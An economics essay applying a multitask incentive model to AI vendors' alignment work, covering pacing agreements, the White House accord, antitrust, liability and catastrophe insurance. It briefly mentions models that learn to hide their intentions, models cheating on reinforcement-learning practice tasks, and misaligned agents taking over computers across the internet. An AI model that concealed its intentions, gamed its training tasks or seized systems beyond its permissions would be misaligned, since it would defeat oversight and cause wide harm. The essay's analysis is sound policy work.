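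That September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He considers the evaluators essential for verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to admitting them whatever its rivals did. As the dilemma predicts, it made no such commitment to slow down, which Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out.

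Two months later, Anthropic did slow down somewhat on its own, postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei called it very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

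This is some evidence that a vendor will give up speed without an agreement. But the cost to Anthropic is hard to judge, because a delay in training affects sales only months later. The company had also released two frontier models earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

### The White House accord

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies accepted no common auditor or testing method. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post, argues that the companies already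 had such arrangements and that the accord contained no deadlines.

The companies have since set some deadlines. They agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The accord does not limit the pace of development, so it leaves α unchanged. It could improve measurement, but auditors report to the company's own board committee, according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). So buyers can reward a good audit only if the company publishes it.

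### Objections to slowing

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement to slow down could count as a restriction of output under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, and that existing exceptions give only partial protection. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had therefore asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the proposed rules would burden newcomers far more than established companies.

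Several current and former antitrust officials think companies can cooperate on safety under existing law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, but says the statement does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The law is therefore least clear about cooperation that would weaken the reward for speed.

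The worked example shows why critics and supporters can disagree about the same agreement. Suppose vendors agree to limit measured work to 0.13 units. A vendor that values alignment work at 0.8 per unit uses the freed resources to raise its alignment work from 0.40 to 0.73 units, and the surplus rises from 0.96 to 1.13. A vendor that places no value on alignment work does none with or without the agreement, and the surplus falls from 0.50 to 0.12. Amodei acknowledges that companies must use the extra time well. An antitrust authority could make any exemption depend on evidence that they do.

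A limit is also harder to sustain than a weaker reward. With α still at 1, another unit of measured work would cost the first vendor 0.5 and earn it 1, so it would gain by secretly exceeding the limit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself and observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A slowdown that froze the companies' positions would benefit the leader most.

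Rivals outside an agreement could take customers from those inside. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* portrayed Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. An American agreement could still help while Chinese models remain well behind, but it would put its members at a greater disadvantage as those models caught up.

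### Forbidding a practice

Holmstrom and Milgrom's Propositions 3 and 4 concern an employee who can spend working hours on personal business. The employer can more easily ban an activity, such as personal phone calls, than limit the time spent on it.

Suppose an hour of work is worth $10 to the employer, who pays the employee α dollars for it. A personal project of t hours is worth 16t − 2t² dollars to the employee. She works on the project until another hour is worth only α to her, so 16 − 4t = α. In the model, α also fixes her total hours, so each hour she spends on the project is one hour less for the employer.

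| Pay per hour of work α | Hours on the project | Value of the project | Value of the lost work | Should the employer allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 2 | $24 | $20 | Yes |
| $4 | 3 | $30 | $30 | Makes no difference |
| $2 | 3.5 | $31.50 | $35 | No |

Under Proposition 3, the employer should allow an activity only if it is worth more than the work it displaces. Someone with a strong reward for the main job should therefore have more freedom, because she will not spend too long on anything else. An employer may also be right to ban a more valuable activity and allow a less valuable one, if the more valuable one attracts too much time. Under Proposition 4, when performance is harder to measure, the best reward for the main job, α, is lower, so the employer should ban more activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain the rigid rules of bureaucracies.

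For an AI vendor, alignment corresponds to the main job, which is poorly measured, and raising scores corresponds to the side business. The market pays little for alignment that nobody can see, and under these propositions that is when the most rules are justified. A legislature or regulator could forbid specified training or release practices, and a leaderboard's operator could forbid vendors from privately testing many variants of a model.

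Amodei's proposed speed limit is a rule of this kind. He wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before a newly trained frontier model helps with research on future models. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work. If building a model took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait would allow four. The 14-day wait probably changes little now because training takes so long, but it would matter more if AI greatly shortened training.

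Anthropic had earlier proposed that a government agency be able to block or withdraw dangerous models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Such thresholds partly address the objection that regulation would crush newcomers.

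A ban spares the enforcer from measuring alignment, but the enforcer must be able to see the banned practice.

| Rule | What the enforcer must observe | How a vendor could comply and still neglect alignment |
|---|---|---|
| No release before an outside audit | The release date and the audit | Prepare the model for that audit |
| No training on benchmark questions | The training data | Train on close imitations of the questions |
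| No use of a new model in capability research for 60 days | Each internal use and its purpose | Describe capability research as safety research |

The last rule is the hardest to enforce because some work, such as training from human feedback, serves both purposes. Even an inspector with complete records might struggle to classify a project.

The comparison with an employee also holds only if time freed by a ban goes back to the main job. A vendor barred from training on benchmark questions can move the same researchers to another way of raising its score. A ban is more useful when the forbidden practice has no close substitute or is itself harmful. For example, training on a model's written reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions.

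### Giving alignment to someone else

A principal can give the unmeasured work to another agent instead of changing the reward for measured work. Propositions 5 to 7 concern two equally able workers and many small tasks that the principal can divide freely between them.

Under Proposition 5, two workers should never share responsibility for a task. Paying both for the same result exposes both to the luck in it, when one could do the task and bear that risk alone. Under Proposition 6, one worker should get the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest. The principal can then reward the measurable tasks strongly without drawing effort away from the rest. Proposition 7 shows that even though the workers are identical, the one with the hard-to-measure tasks should have less strenuous work and weaker incentives.

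In the worked example, suppose one team does only measured work at an α of 1, and another does only alignment work on fixed pay. If the tasks competed solely because the same people did both, the term 0.5·t₁·t₂ disappears from the cost. The first team does 1 unit of work and the second 0.80, for a surplus of 1.62, compared with 1.13 under the best incentive for a single team. (This leaves out the cost of hiring the second team.)

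A vendor could make its safety researchers' pay and promotion independent of scores and launch dates. That would help keep their attention on safety, but it wouldn't secure their computing power or their influence over releases. In the multitask model, the principal wants both easily measured and hard-to-measure work, but the market rewards the managers who divide a vendor's chips between teams for performance. OpenAI's Superalignment team had its own task and leaders but, according to people familiar with its work, never received the computing power it was promised.

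An outside institute with its own funding does not compete for the vendor's budget. Governments or charities could pay it a fixed grant, which suits work that is hard to measure. But it needs the vendor's permission to examine unreleased models, and it cannot change how the vendor trains them. Proposition 5 does not count against having such an institute check the safety team's work, because the model assumes that two people's efforts on a task are interchangeable and so leaves out errors a second person might catch.

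Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that a principal cannot always separate producing output from maintaining its quality. This is a serious problem for AI, especially for some kinds of alignment work. A separate team can test finished models, monitor them in use, and look for failures nobody has seen before. Quality is much harder to separate from output in the design of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, since the same choices determine what the model learns and whether it can cheat.

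For work like that, the vendor can weaken the reward for output across the whole job, or let a separate reviewer reject bad tasks. Anthropic's backlog of unchecked practice tasks showed that a reviewer helps only if the vendor accepts no more tasks than the reviewer can check.

Separating tasks can also reduce the surplus if work on one makes the other easier, because separate teams lose that benefit. In the version of the worked example where the tasks are complements, a single team under the best incentive produces a surplus of 3.53, and splitting the work reduces it to 1.62. Holmstrom and Milgrom's results on job design exclude this case, as does Proposition 1. A vendor that uses the same human ratings to teach helpfulness and honesty may do better to keep that work in one team.

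### Ownership and liability

Proposition 2 concerns work that produces sales now and also changes the value of an asset, such as a shop's reputation. Sales are measurable, but nobody can measure the change in the asset's value well enough to base pay on it. That gain or loss goes to the asset's owner.

If an employer owns the asset a worker uses, a bonus for sales leads the worker to neglect the asset, so a fixed wage is best. If the worker owns it, she benefits from looking after it, so she needs a strong reward for sales to keep her from neglecting them. Ownership exposes her to more risk, so it is the better arrangement when she doesn't mind risk much and luck has little effect on sales and the asset's value. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains that run some restaurants themselves and franchise others. Franchisees paid the chain at most 10% of their sales and kept the rest, while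 managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives.

An AI vendor is strongly rewarded for sales and owns its brand, but much of the damage from a misaligned model falls on other people. The vendor is like a courier who is paid per delivery but drives someone else's van. Liability changes this by making the vendor pay for the damage. If the vendor in the worked example had to pay for all the harm from missing alignment work, it would do the ideal 1.73 units, the same amount as if customers immediately traced all the harm to it.

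Legislatures and courts can impose liability without measuring alignment beforehand, but what a court must establish afterwards depends on the rule. Under strict liability, it needs to establish only the harm and its cause. Under a fault-based rule, it must also decide whether the vendor took reasonable care. The court then faces a milder version of the buyer's measurement problem, because it can demand internal records and concentrate on one failure. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei favours keeping fault-based liability and adding regulation. Thezvi agrees that liability alone would not be enough.

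Under either rule, vendors are not held liable for harm that victims never discover or cannot trace to them, so liability, like reputation, encourages vendors to work on visible failures. Damage from bad advice is also harder to discover than an asset's loss of value, which the owner learns about when she tries to sell the asset.

### Accidents larger than the company

A company cannot lose more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if its assets are too small to cover the damages it might owe. Amodei fears that misaligned AI agents could soon take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which could be more than even a very large vendor's assets.

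Suppose a vendor with $100 billion in assets has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that costs $500 billion. A precaution that costs $200 million a year would halve that chance and save society an average of $250 million a year, so the vendor should take it. But without insurance, the vendor would save an average of only $50 million a year, because it can lose at most $100 billion.

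| Insurance | Expected yearly saving to the vendor | Would it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | No |
| First $100 billion, premium reflects the precaution | $100 million | No |
| Full $500 billion, premium reflects the precaution | $250 million | Yes |
| Full $500 billion, premium the same either way | 0 | No |

Compulsory insurance solves the problem only if the cover is large enough and the insurer can tell whether the vendor has taken the precaution. With full cover at a flat premium, the vendor has less reason to be careful than with no insurance, an effect economists call moral hazard.

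*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. First, an insurer must have a problem to correct, such as a judgment-proof company, a race for market share or overly optimistic founders. Second, the insurer must do enough to correct it. It can charge careful companies less, make companies bear part of each loss, inspect their conduct, refuse cover, or pay for safety research. Trout finds insurance most promising for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers, because the market does little to discipline companies for those accidents.

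Insurers have often failed at this. Trout cites critics who found that insurers underpriced risks to gain market share and encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information. In multitask terms, an insurer's price is visible but few people can see how much effort it puts into inspection, so an insurer competing for customers may cut both. Its checklist can also become one more measure for vendors to satisfy.

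Trout therefore recommends that the law require leading AI companies to insure against catastrophes, but not routine losses. Ideally, the companies would share one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each company would then have a stake in how carefully the others behaved, and the insurer would have no competitor to undercut. The law would bar a company from using an insurer that it alone owns. Trout also finds that insurance works best alongside liability without fault or liability concentrated on a single party.

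A mutual owned by a few AI companies might still be too lenient with all of them, for example by setting lax standards that save every member money. It would also have to estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened. Even with a good estimate, it might be unable to raise $500 billion after an accident. A government would then bear part of the loss, and the vendors' incentive would weaken again. Trout works for an AI insurance company that has an interest in such a mandate but did not fund the research.

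### Companies with a mission

If nobody can measure, reward or enforce alignment work, much depends on whether the vendor wants to do it. The economists Besley and Ghatak (2005) argued that an organisation with a mission can rely on weaker financial incentives when it attracts people who share that mission. Founders can choose a legal form that supports such a mission. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

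But motivation alone does not protect alignment work when α rises, as the evidence from nonprofit nursing homes suggested. The table shows the effect in the worked example.

| Value the vendor places on a unit of alignment work | Alignment work at α = 1 | Alignment work at α = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 1.2 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

The same increase in α costs both vendors 0.27 units.

Motivated employees may help spread alignment work between companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. If so, the market for researchers can reward practices that customers never see, since applicants often know people inside. This resembles the case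 in Bénabou and Tirole's model where workers differ only in how much they care and competition for them does no harm. thezvi suggests that some candidates may cite these practices to fit in, which would lead rival companies to overestimate the practices' importance.

Under Amodei's strategy, a company can pull others towards better practices more strongly if it is in the lead, but he admits that staying there also accelerates AI development. Trying to raise the standard of alignment work may therefore also raise the reward for performance.

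The record of Anthropic's commitments under competition is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi compares Nathan Calvin's list of complaints with Amodei's reply. Amodei points to choices that cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological information aggressively, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list includes heavy spending on automating AI research and a 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy, which dropped its promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. thezvi accepts that Amodei's examples were costly but thinks the company had to make several of those choices for other reasons.

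Each side chose its own examples, so the lists cannot show how often Anthropic keeps its promises. But the promise it dropped would have been hardest to keep when competitors were close behind, which is when the multitask argument predicts that a company will drop a commitment. The six-week delay in training counts against that prediction, because Anthropic announced it while Google was releasing new models.

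Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 will be a further test. The company repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, which may have put off some who cared only about profit. Shareholders who bought anyway may still press for faster releases if a rival takes the lead. Anthropic could rewrite its earlier promise by itself, but a commitment that customers or a regulator could enforce would be harder to abandon under that pressure.
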